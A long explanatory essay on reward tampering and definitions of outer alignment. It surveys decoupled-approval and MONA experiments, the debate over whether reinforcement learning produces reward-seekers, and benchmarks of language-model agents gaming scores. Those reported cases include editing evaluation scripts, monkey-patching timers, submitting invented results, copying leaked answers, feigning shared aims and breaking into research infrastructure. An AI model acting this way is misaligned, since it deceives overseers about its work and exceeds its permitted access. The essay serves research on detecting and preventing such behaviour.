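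Suppose the agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to the next approval reading. The supervisor gives working an approval of 1 and pressing an approval of 0. An ordinary learner reads 1 after working and 10 after pressing, so it learns to press. If a decoupled learner presses half the time, its queries about working return 1 or 11, depending on whether it pressed, and average 6. Its queries about pressing return 0 or 10 and average 5. Working still scores 1 higher because the button raises the readings for both queries equally.

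The guarantee generalises this. If tampering adds some amount c to the reading, and c doesn't depend on the query, it contributes

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

to the expected update. The two averages separate because the algorithm samples a and k independently. The second is zero, since the probabilities of all the queries must sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The expected update is therefore exactly what it would be with no corruption.

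An overwrite that replaces the reading with a constant doesn't fit this assumption, but a similar calculation applies if it affects only one reading. When the agent tampers with probability p, the constant contributes nothing to the update on average, and the rest of the update is multiplied by 1 − p, so it still points in the right direction. If the overwrite is permanent, learning stops altogether.

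The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own approval. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 to the approval only when the query is also about pressing, perhaps because it plays the supervisor a message praising button-pressing. Approval then averages 10p for queries about pressing and 1 for queries about working, so training discourages pressing when p is below 0.1 and encourages it when p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work in such cases if the harmful action is rare enough at the start, but they leave the proof to future work.

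They tested the algorithm on the apple task in REALab and counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Approval came from a network trained on the true rewards rather than from people.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, read directly with no blocks involved | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
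| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The learner in the first row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from knocking into them. Decoupling brings the policy-gradient learner down to 6% too, but most of the improvement, from 78% to 18%, came before that, from replacing reward with approval and maximising it one step at a time. Uesato and colleagues caution that this earlier change helps only when the route to the goal doesn't pass many opportunities to tamper and no single action amounts to a whole plan for tampering.

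The detector caught every episode of tampering by a reward learner it hadn't seen before. But a learner trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes. The penalty had made the detector's output part of the reading that the learner was trained to raise.

### Tests with language models

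These experiments, from 2020, used game-playing networks as agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related method, MONA, on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what the action led to.

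One of their tasks resembles Finnveden's easy questions. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that must pass them. It is rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces the choice of tests, and the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so trivial code could pass them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did much better on high-quality held-out tests. In a small grid world, ordinary training also taught an agent to block a camera and then score twice, while training with MONA did not.

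Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and MONA can't prevent tricks that take a single step. If the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes, multi-step tricks can return. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may also prevent a model from finding good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

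Africa and Ting tried a simpler separation with the small models that graded their own answers. When the grade no longer set the reward, the models inflated their grades less but remained overconfident. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understood its situation might still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

Limited exploration can also keep a model from finding safer behaviour, which is less reassuring than the case of the rarely sampled tampering action. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of older grid-world safety tests into text. Each of the tests relevant here has an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. When they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on the observed reward, it rose while the hidden reward stayed flat or fell. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the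 models' initial competence, which lets them quickly find a strategy that earns some reward and settle on it before trying a safer one. Prompts to explore and a bonus for varied behaviour didn't fix this.

The behaviour a model settles on may not be optimal, even for the observed reward. In a boat race with rewards for crossing arrow tiles, GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, stepped on and off one tile and averaged 9.4 observed points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as intended and averaged 24.1. A learner that fails to explore can miss either tampering or the intended behaviour, depending on which it would have to discover.

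### Is reward what gets optimised?

The same dependence on what a policy happens to try is central to a long debate about whether reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward. Gao's argument that the global optima of the reward function are tampering policies doesn't by itself show which policies an algorithm reaches. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) deals with policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Its main point is that reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to it.

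Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While it does so, its network responds to trash and cans, so each press strengthens those responses. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has never strengthened any tendency to seek such changes. A clever robot would also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of putting trash in the can.

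Textbook theorems prove that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real robot that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. He also disputes the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward, noting that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training, like redness in the earlier example of the maze with red doors.

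That reply works only while reward and success at the task always go together, and the most serious objection concerns cases where they don't. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will outscore a policy of trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Finnveden adds that when people provide the ratings, a model can almost always do slightly better by considering what they will rate highly. These small differences occur throughout ordinary training, so the objection doesn't depend on a robot stumbling on a button.

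Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks the outcome is harder to predict. An agent might come to value the task early, while doing the task still coincides with getting reward, and later be smart enough to avoid experiences that would change its values. A bias toward simpler networks could also outweigh a small advantage in reward. Both possibilities make it less certain that training will eventually select whatever gets higher reward, but an engineer can't rely much on either.

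Gao argues that a strong enough search would still select tampering policies. One objection is that an algorithm can only give credit to what a policy actually does. When a program chooses between two branches, the gradient carries information only about the branch the program took. A response to this objection is that reinforcement learning needn't work by making small changes to the current policy. An algorithm could use its own model of the world to predict that an untried policy would set the register to a large number, and then install that policy.

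Both sides are right about the algorithms they describe. REINFORCE can't credit an action that never occurs, and an algorithm that searches over predicted readings can find tampering before any policy has tried it. Population-based training is closer to REINFORCE, since it only copies learners that already exist, but it still reversed what gradient descent had selected. Turner accepts that a robot that hits the button by accident early on will become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect.

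### What the trained model wants

The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first, that a tampering policy is optimal, follows from a definition of the optimum and a list of allowed models. The second, that training selects such a policy, depends on the update rule, any outer loop and what the policy tries. The third, that the trained model wants a high reward, is about what it would do in situations where getting reward and pursuing its other possible goals require different actions. REALab's imitation learner had a tampering optimum available, but training didn't select it. Its reward learner did learn to tamper, but it could have carried the blocks about because it wanted a large number, because it wanted the blocks in a certain place, or out of habit.

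Even good behaviour can be misleading. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, an agent scores well on the hidden measure if it doesn't resist being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum, but in its written reasoning it treated the tile marked "I", for interruption, as an object to collect, and when it was shut down it concluded that it had picked the object up.

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. By 2025 he thought such systems more likely than he had in 2022, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training may therefore strengthen an existing tendency to think about reward, which his original argument assumed wouldn't exist. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer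 unprompted. He says he would be proved wrong by a system that nobody had instructed to seek reward or trained on examples of seeking it, if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings and did so by interfering with the reward signal itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats it as established that language models can tamper with their reward, and identifies whether they would do so under natural conditions as the main open question.

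## AI systems that changed how they were scored

Programs tampered with their scores, without being asked to, well before today's language models. One example is GenProg, an automatic program repair system that tries to fix faults in other software by imitating evolution. It makes altered copies of a faulty program, runs each copy against a set of tests, and lets the copies that pass the most tests produce the most offspring.

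*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In one set of experiments on repairing programs, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted all the files of correct outputs when it ran. With nothing to compare outputs against, the scoring code gave that program and all the others perfect scores.

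This is similar to the model that overwrites its loss and then outputs a constant. Deleting a label helps a program even more than editing one, because the forecaster that records rain every day still has to forecast rain to match its records, whereas any output would be acceptable once the files were gone.

While the files were missing, the program that had deleted them had no advantage, because the other programs scored just as well. The embedded definition compares models as if the engineer ran each one on a fresh computer, but these programs shared a machine, so one program's action changed the scores of the rest. The story therefore shows that a program can get a perfect score by destroying the labels, but it is weak evidence that evolution favours programs that do.

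### Did the scorer change?

GenProg also produced a program that actually did output a constant. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used GenProg to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The program passed without tampering with anything, because the test is a function of the output, and an empty list satisfies both the mathematical function and the code that computes it.

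In one case the system found an answer that a fixed scorer overrated, and in the other it changed the scorer or the files the scorer reads. The Cartesian and embedded readings differ only in the second case. Africa and Ting make a similar distinction because an overrated answer calls for a better scoring rule, while tampering calls for a design in which the system can't control its own reward.

One way to tell them apart is to score the system's final output again with an untouched copy of the scorer and its files. Lehman and colleagues describe several other cases where one can use this test.

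| What evolved | Why it scored well | Score from an untouched copy |
|---|---|---|
| A program that deleted the correct outputs | The scorer had nothing to compare | Falls |
| A sorting program that returned an empty list | Nothing was out of order | Stays high |
| Programs that slept forever | Sleeping didn't count towards a limit on processor use | Stays high |
| Software for braking aircraft that applied enormous force | The force was too large to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero | Stays high |
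| A board-game player that moved absurdly far away | Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed | Stays high against the same opponents |

The braking software is a less obvious case because the number in the computer was plainly wrong. But the simulator would make the same error whenever it received the same commands, so it computed a fixed function, though not the one its designers meant. The same was true of the text-writing model whose reward had the wrong sign.

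The board game, a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board played by students' programs at the University of Texas in 1997, is harder to classify. When the evolved player chose a very distant square, its opponents expanded their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and forfeited the match. The forfeits were genuine, so the player hadn't changed the scorer. In the abstract game, where players can't run out of memory, the same move is close to useless. A program can therefore benefit from the physical effects of its official output without tampering with the score, and the re-scoring test will miss this if it uses the same opponents on the same computers.

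Evaluators need to examine the scoring rule even if they monitor what a system accesses. *BenchShield* (2026) presents a tool for checking whether an AI agent got its score by a legitimate route. It points out that a run can respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak scoring criterion.

### Shortcuts under a fixed scorer

The recent cases involve language-model agents, which can edit files and run programs as well as write text. Much of what researchers call reward hacking by these agents does not change the scorer. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests in which the scorer is read-only and the shortcut is in the data.

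Each agent received training data and a public test set, and tried to build a model with the best score on the public set. The researchers kept a second test set hidden. In one of the three tasks, each example belonged to some entity e, such as a customer or a device, and had the target

y = β·x + b_e + noise.

Here x is a list of 50 measurements, β is a pattern that a model can learn from them, and b_e is an offset specific to the entity that can't be inferred from the measurements. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test set, so a model could average an entity's known targets to recover its offset. This didn't work on the hidden set, which contained only new entities. In the second task, the training data included planted near-copies of test examples. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so the expected accuracy without cheating was only 50%.

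Two language models judged whether each finished solution relied on a shortcut. Across seven agents, they classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared entities and 16.3% on the coin flips. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the rule. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of the runs that both judges classed as hacking.

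In the regression tasks, every solution classed as hacking did worse on the hidden data than on the public data. The median increase in error was 1.005, compared with 0.012 for the other solutions. This increase shows how much the shortcut inflated the public score, but it doesn't independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because they could see the hidden scores.

All of those public scores were correct, however. An untouched copy of the scorer would have given the same number for the same predictions on the same data. The hidden score was lower because the data had changed. A model that looks up b_e does better on the public test set than one that doesn't, and it would also do better for a bank whose future customers were all existing ones. It does worse on the population of new entities the researchers had in mind. The high rate is therefore evidence about the choice of distribution P,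 not about how often the same agents would overwrite a score.

### A model that supplies its own grade

The self-grading models that Africa and Ting trained are harder to classify. Their lemma applies if manipulation can always get the maximum reward and honest work falls short of it by some margin. A model that grades itself can always give itself full marks, so the lemma applies unless the model does the task perfectly, in which case an honest grade would also be full marks.

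As a control, Africa and Ting also had the models grade themselves while an external measure of the answer set the reward. The prompts were the same as when the grade was the reward, so any difference came from the link between grade and reward. Each run had 500 rounds of REINFORCE, cycling through 100 examples of a task.

Grade inflation here is the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. On film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative when it didn't.

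Africa and Ting suggest that full marks are more attractive early in training when a task is ambiguous. The gap between an honest grade and full marks may be enough to explain the pattern. With an external reward, Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.20 on summaries, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, so an honest grade would have left about 0.80 to gain. A model that classifies most reviews correctly has much less to gain.

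Whether the scorer changed depends on what counts as the scorer. The rule that copied the grade into the reward stayed the same throughout, but the model was also the grader, and training changed its weights. A saved copy of the original model might well have given the final summaries lower marks. If the model counts as part of the scorer, then training did change the scorer, though through the ordinary weight update and not because the model interfered with a file.

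### Agents that can edit the evaluator

A more direct test puts the scoring code where the agent can edit it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve small machine-learning models for credit risk, image classification and the sentiment of short texts. The agents could edit files in a workspace that also contained the script for calculating the final score. Atinafu and Cohen calculated a trusted score in addition to the reported one. In the protected arrangements, the trusted score came from a copy of the code outside the workspace.

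They tried four arrangements, first with a scripted attacker and then with agents that received only a request to improve the score.

| Arrangement | Scripted attacker changes the evaluator | Scripted attacker reads test data in training | Unscripted agents successfully tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| External copy calculates the score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data in training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
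| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reading the test data improves an agent's answers, while changing the evaluator changes how those answers are scored. The table shows that protecting against one doesn't prevent the other. The unscripted agents never read the test data in training, but when they could change the evaluator, their reported scores were often well above the trusted ones.

An overwrite succeeds only if the engineer reads the changed value, and the external copy prevents that. An agent can still edit the script in its workspace, but the edit doesn't affect the score. The external copy also made the unscripted agents' median run about 25% to 31% longer.

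The 50% figure calls for some caution because both language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, were small, and any change to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, even a clumsy one. The figure also combines two agent designs and was the same for both models, as would happen if one design always edited the script and the other never did. The result is good evidence that agents can raise a reported score this way without being told to, but it is a poor guide to how often other agents would.

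*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested larger models on longer tasks, including cleaning data and training a model on it, using server logs to find the cause of a fault, reconstructing damaged records and making code run faster. Each of the 13 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, worked in an isolated computer environment with files and programming tools. The instructions didn't mention cheating or oversight. A grader outside the environment recalculated the right answers, and a separate program checked the logs of each run for exploits.

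The share of evaluations with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 11.8%. But these rates pool six kinds of exploit, most of which don't involve changing the scorer. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It saw that the checker never loaded the model, so it submitted an empty file along with invented results. The scorer was unchanged in both runs, and it overrated both submissions.

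Thaman uses "tampering" only for changes to the code or state that the evaluation depends on. In one example, a model's written reasoning included a proposal to change the number of iterations in a speed test, which would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. Tampering was the most common kind of exploit for o3 and the second most common for o1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Across all models, the two most common kinds were skipping or faking required steps (31% of exploits) and using leaked information (24%), so tampering accounted for no more than about a quarter.

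Models used more exploits when tasks were harder to do honestly, even though the available shortcuts were the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls in the harder versions, compared with 12 in the easier ones. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the latter increase is too small to be significant by itself. This is roughly what the earlier comparison between forecasting and overwriting would predict, because a less attractive honest option makes the alternative relatively better.

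Protecting the evaluation worked here too. Stricter checks, protected files and less access to irrelevant files reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

### Verdicts produced where the agent can write

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already reported score manipulation in 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, cite its finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than 30% of evaluation runs. The models' methods included monkey-patching, or replacing part of a program while it runs. Thaman notes that METR had seen o3 do this sort of thing on tasks that measured time. If a program replaces the function that reads the clock, slow code can get a fast time. The recorded time then differs from the true running time, which is what the researchers meant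 to measure.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find out how many standard tests of AI agents allow such mismatches. BenchJack is an AI system that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the work, and they used it on ten popular benchmarks. Each exploit had to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

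BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. In six of the ten, the main flaw was that the agent and the scorer shared an environment, or that the scorer relied on results the agent could alter. In two more, the evaluator ran code or commands the agent had supplied. The main flaws in the remaining two included answers the agent could access and weak scoring rules, which are problems even when the agent cannot alter the scorer.

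For most of these benchmarks, the allowed models include some that can produce their own verdict. Such a model outranks every honest agent that solves fewer tasks than it records as solved. But if a model could also write a percentage above 100 into the results, even a perfect score from BenchJack wouldn't be the embedded optimum.

Wang and colleagues set out to produce these exploits, so their results show what is possible but don't measure how often models do it. The results also show that preventing exploits depends heavily on the physical separation between the agent and the scorer. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones for many of the benchmarks. The shared environments were particularly hard to fix, because patching the code could not move the scorer out of the agent's reach. On four benchmarks with better separation, three rounds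 of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

### When the score also trains the model

In the tests by Atinafu and Cohen and by Thaman, the score had no effect on the models' weights. The tests show that trained models sometimes alter their scores. Finding out whether training leads models to do this requires cases in which the score affects the weights.

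Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning may make exploits more common. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but the developers trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, and the gap was similar in all four groups of tasks. The rest of their later training also differed, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The rates also include leaked answers and faked steps, so they don't measure tampering alone.

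In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned during training to hack its reward on coding tasks could also misbehave in other settings, as Thaman recounts. In some tests it pretended to share its developers' aims or took actions resembling sabotage. This makes reward hacking in training a wider safety concern, but misbehaviour elsewhere isn't evidence that the model was pursuing the recorded reward, because sabotaging an unrelated task may earn it no reward.

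According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's security evaluations broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents did this largely to find solutions, but it did not improve their scores.

In its investigation, OpenAI also found that during an earlier training run, which had contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the evaluations.

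One agent in the investigation had to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface to obtain the original program, then submitted a copy and received a high reward. This seriously breached its limits but didn't change the scorer, since an untouched copy of the tests would have given the stolen program the same high mark. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen attacks on the surrounding computer even when the reward accurately measures a fixed function.

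These training results all involve a reward, and the evolved program that deleted its labels was also selected by its score. In none of these cases did a predictor learn through supervised training to change its labels or overwrite its loss. The gradient in supervised training leaves out any effect the predictor has on the label file.

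## What the choice does to definitions of outer alignment

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced outer alignment in 2019, they described it as aligning the loss function with the intended goal. That leaves open what it takes for a formula to be aligned with a goal. Suppose people want as much as possible of some quantity U. A strict answer would require

L = −aU + b

for some positive constant a and any constant b, so that a lower loss always meant more of U. Evan Hubinger thought this nearly impossible to achieve, and in 2020 he proposed a weaker condition that concerns only the best models.

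A model M is a function from the set X of possible inputs to the set A of possible outputs. A loss L assigns a number to each such function, and L* is the lowest of these numbers. Hubinger calls L outer aligned at optimum if every model M with L(M) = L* is trying to do what we want.

A commenter asked why the definition needs the word "trying", since a perfect model would surely do what we want. Hubinger answered that the optimum he had in mind makes honest mistakes. He was defending imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. Perfect imitation would produce the answers of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The people in the tree can get things wrong, but Hubinger thought there was a strong case that they were trying to help. He contrasted this with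 training a model to win the approval of a person who consults it. Nobody knows what the best model for that objective looks like, and if models can talk people into approving bad answers, such models would appear at every level of the tree.

Hubinger cared about the optimum, even though no real training run reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize hard for it. A loss can be a good proxy for today's models and a bad one for stronger models that push it lower. If the best possible models are aligned, the proxy can't diverge from the goal at the optimum.

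Hubinger considered four standard ways a proxy can fail. He thought alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out two of them: a relationship that breaks down at extreme values, and a correlation that disappears when somebody acts on the proxy directly. In the other two, selecting for a high score also selects for error, or a model games the proxy for its own purposes. These can't persist in the limit, but they can still cause harm before the limit is reached, so he didn't regard alignment at optimum as a guarantee of safety.

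The property also doesn't guarantee that the model is useful. Another commenter observed that HCH would be trivially safe if the people in the tree followed an instruction to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger treats usefulness as a separate requirement, which he calls competitiveness.

### Later wordings

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, replaced "trying to do what we want" with a chain of definitions:

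- An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.
- A model is intent aligned if the best policy for the objective it appears to pursue is impact aligned.
- A model is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

The reference to the best policy came out of a discussion with readers, one of whom described a weak robot whose only goal is to beat him at chess. It seems harmless because it can only look for good moves, but a stronger robot with the same goal might drug his tea. Under the final wording, the weak robot also fails the definition if the best policy for winning includes drugging the opponent. That depends on what the robot can affect. If a policy can only choose moves on a board, the best policy just plays very good chess.

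Hubinger uses "perfect training and infinite data" to mean that the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, including those after training. A reader objected that a model could then succeed by memorising a finite list of answers. Hubinger replied that he needed the condition only for inputs the model actually receives, because a condition on all possible inputs would rely on a counterfactual and be harder to define. For reinforcement learning, he asks for the best policy in the environment the model actually experiences. He conceded that a reward function may have no clear value over the whole world, and he thinks outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

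The looser question in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* is about one hypothetical model that is trying to optimise the loss, whereas the formal definition covers every model with the lowest loss, whatever that model is trying to do. A perfect digit classifier, for example, might not be trying to optimise anything. All of these wordings refer to optimal performance, so they all depend on what counts as the loss.

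### Harm that the loss permits

An argument by a commenter called Ofer shows that, on the Cartesian reading, the 2020 definition is far too strict. For any optimal model M, we can construct a second model M′ that first hacks the operating system or commits "mind crimes" (wrongs done to simulated minds), then computes exactly what M computes. For every input x, M′(x) = M(x), so L(M′) = L(M). M′ is therefore also optimal, but it isn't trying to do what we want. The argument works for any loss that depends only on outputs, however carefully designed.

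This objection applies the tie between the honest rain forecaster and the one that also erases a hard drive to a definition of outer alignment. Strictly, it exposes an ambiguity in the definition, which needs models to be functions when we rank them and programs when we judge them. If a model is a function from X to A, then M and M′ are the same model, because they are the same function. But a function doesn't try to do anything, and two programs that compute it can have very different effects on the rest of the computer. If a model is a program, "trying" makes more sense, and Ofer's argument works.

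Ofer allowed for losses that no model minimises. Such a loss automatically counts as outer aligned at optimum, because "every optimal model is aligned" is true when there are no optimal models. This happens with some classes of softmax network, where the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches its lower bound. For these classes, the loss would count as outer aligned at optimum whatever text the network was learning to imitate, which is plainly not what Hubinger intended.

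He later added that his conclusion might fail for a loss that depends on something besides the model's output, such as a regularisation term like weight decay. This term can break the tie between M and M′, but that doesn't establish that any loss passes, because every harmful program would have to score worse than the best harmless one, and a penalty on size or weights doesn't measure harm.

### Harm that the loss rewards

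The embedded reading produces a different failure, which came up in a discussion of tic-tac-toe under *Will capabilities generalise more?*, an essay that collects arguments about whether AI systems' abilities will outrun their alignment. Alex Turner had asked what it could mean for a reward function to capture what somebody really wants. Another participant proposed a reward function for player X: +1 when X has won, −1 when O has won, and 0 on every other turn and for a draw. He stipulated that he really wanted X to win in as few turns as possible.

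The example needs a small correction even on paper. Wins on the third and fifth moves both earn a total of +1, so the reward favours quick wins only if later rewards count for less. Turner objected to the real-world version. He quoted Hubinger's definition and pointed out that some models set the reward to +1, or show themselves a winning position over and over. These models are optimal but don't play tic-tac-toe in any real sense.

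Whether a model that writes its own rewards beats a fair player depends on the opponent and on what the model can write. Against a perfect opponent, a fair player can only draw, for a total of 0, so a model that writes a single +1 does better. Against an opponent who always blunders, a fair player also earns +1 by winning, so the two models score the same. But X can move up to five times in a game, and a model that records +1 after each move gets 5, while a fair player gets at most 1. The objective fails even when the scores are equal, because the definition requires every optimal model to be aligned.

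Turner meant this as a criticism of the definition. By Hubinger's standard, nobody has solved the alignment problem for tic-tac-toe, yet people train programs to play it without trouble.

An appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) gives a general version of the argument. Suppose a real-world procedure produces high numbers only if good things are happening. As in Gao's argument, an AI system that can affect enough of the world could raise the number further by modifying the output directly. A search for the highest output therefore finds tampering or something else unrelated to what people want.

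Penalising tampering doesn't necessarily help, because the penalty may stop once the agent controls P. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step, while tampering loses 100 points per step for the first ten steps and earns 10 points per step from then on. After n steps (n ≥ 10), the honest agent has n points and the tampering agent has −1,000 + 10(n − 10). The tampering agent has the higher total from step 123 onwards. Turner's argument therefore assumes that the agent's score covers a long period and that nobody switches the agent off during the early steps.

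It also requires agents that can reach P and a number that can still increase. With those qualifications, almost no loss meets the definition of outer alignment on the embedded reading either.

The two failures lead to the same verdict but have little else in common. Here is how some rain forecasters fare if an overwrite always works and the computer can't store a loss below zero.

| Model | Optimal on the Cartesian reading | Optimal on the embedded reading |
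|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 0.8 and 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Forecasts 0.8 and 0.3 and erases a hard drive | Yes | No |
| Overwrites the loss and always forecasts 0.55 | No | Yes |
| Overwrites the loss and forecasts 0.8 and 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

Under the Cartesian definition, a harmful forecaster can still be optimal. Erasing the drive leaves the loss unchanged, so optimizing harder gives a model no reason to do it, and a penalty of any size would break the tie in favour of the harmless forecaster. Under the embedded definition, tampering by overwriting lowers the loss by 0.556 nats. A penalty would have to be larger than that, and the model would have to be unable to alter the penalty.

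Hubinger wanted a test to detect proxies that fail under optimization pressure. Failing this test on the embedded reading is evidence of such a proxy, at least where the training method can find the tampering. The Cartesian reading doesn't provide this evidence, because every loss that depends only on outputs fails in the same way, including losses that would cause no problems.

One could weaken the definition to require only that at least one optimal model be aligned. A commenter who had discussed the terms with Hubinger leaned toward this version because he thought it practically impossible to find an objective for which every optimal policy is aligned. On the Cartesian reading, log loss would then pass because the honest forecaster is optimal, even if many harmful models are optimal too. But a loss that gives every model a score of zero would also pass, since every model is optimal for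 it and some are presumably aligned. On the embedded reading, whether log loss passes would depend on whether the model in the last row of the table counts as aligned, since it forecasts as well as possible but also falsifies its own record.

### Counting every channel

Hubinger keeps the word "every" in his definition and repairs it by changing what counts as a model and a loss. When a commenter asked about a model that hacks its loss through a security hole in the hardware or software, Hubinger said he would call that an outer alignment failure, because he regards the ways a loss can be hacked as part of its specification. Asked whether the loss depends only on a model's official inputs and outputs, he said he would include all possible input and output channels when treating the model as a function.

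The latter answer handles Ofer's twin by treating it as a different function from the honest forecaster. Suppose a forecaster outputs a pair (q, s), where q is a probability and s is everything else the program does to the computer. On a cloudy morning, the honest forecaster outputs (0.8, nothing) and its twin outputs (0.8, drive erased), so a loss function can assign them different values.

But a loss that could distinguish the two forecasters may still score them equally. Log loss does, because it depends on q and ignores s. Breaking the tie requires a loss that scores s, so somebody has to decide how bad it is to erase a drive, slow down another program, send a message or heat the room. That is much harder than scoring a weather forecast. Such a loss also requires a complete list of channels, and there may not be one for a program that is part of the physical world, as Demski and Garrabrant's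 Emmy illustrates.

Hubinger's other answer, about hacking, leads towards the embedded reading. If the specification of the loss includes every way of changing its value, then the loss of a model that overwrites memory is whatever number it writes. The loss then favors harm that it previously only permitted. Ordinary log loss therefore fails to be outer aligned under both answers, though for different reasons.

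A later exchange shows why Hubinger wanted to include the channels. He holds that a deceptive model, one that behaves well in order to misbehave later, is always an inner alignment failure, because it must eventually give a bad output and so isn't optimal on all its data. A commenter replied that the model could give the correct output on every input and do its damage by hacking the computer while it ran. Hubinger answered that the hack could be counted as output too, since he was only defining things in the abstract. With that definition, his claim about deception holds only if the loss penalises the hack; otherwise the deceptive model is still optimal.

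He also accepted that a loss is outer aligned only relative to a class of models. His definition uses the class of all functions, which he calls obviously too large but fully general. More losses would count as outer aligned under a narrower class, such as networks that can't write to the training computer's memory. But those results wouldn't carry over to more capable models, which were the ones Hubinger had in mind when he worried about Goodhart's law.

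### A right answer to every question

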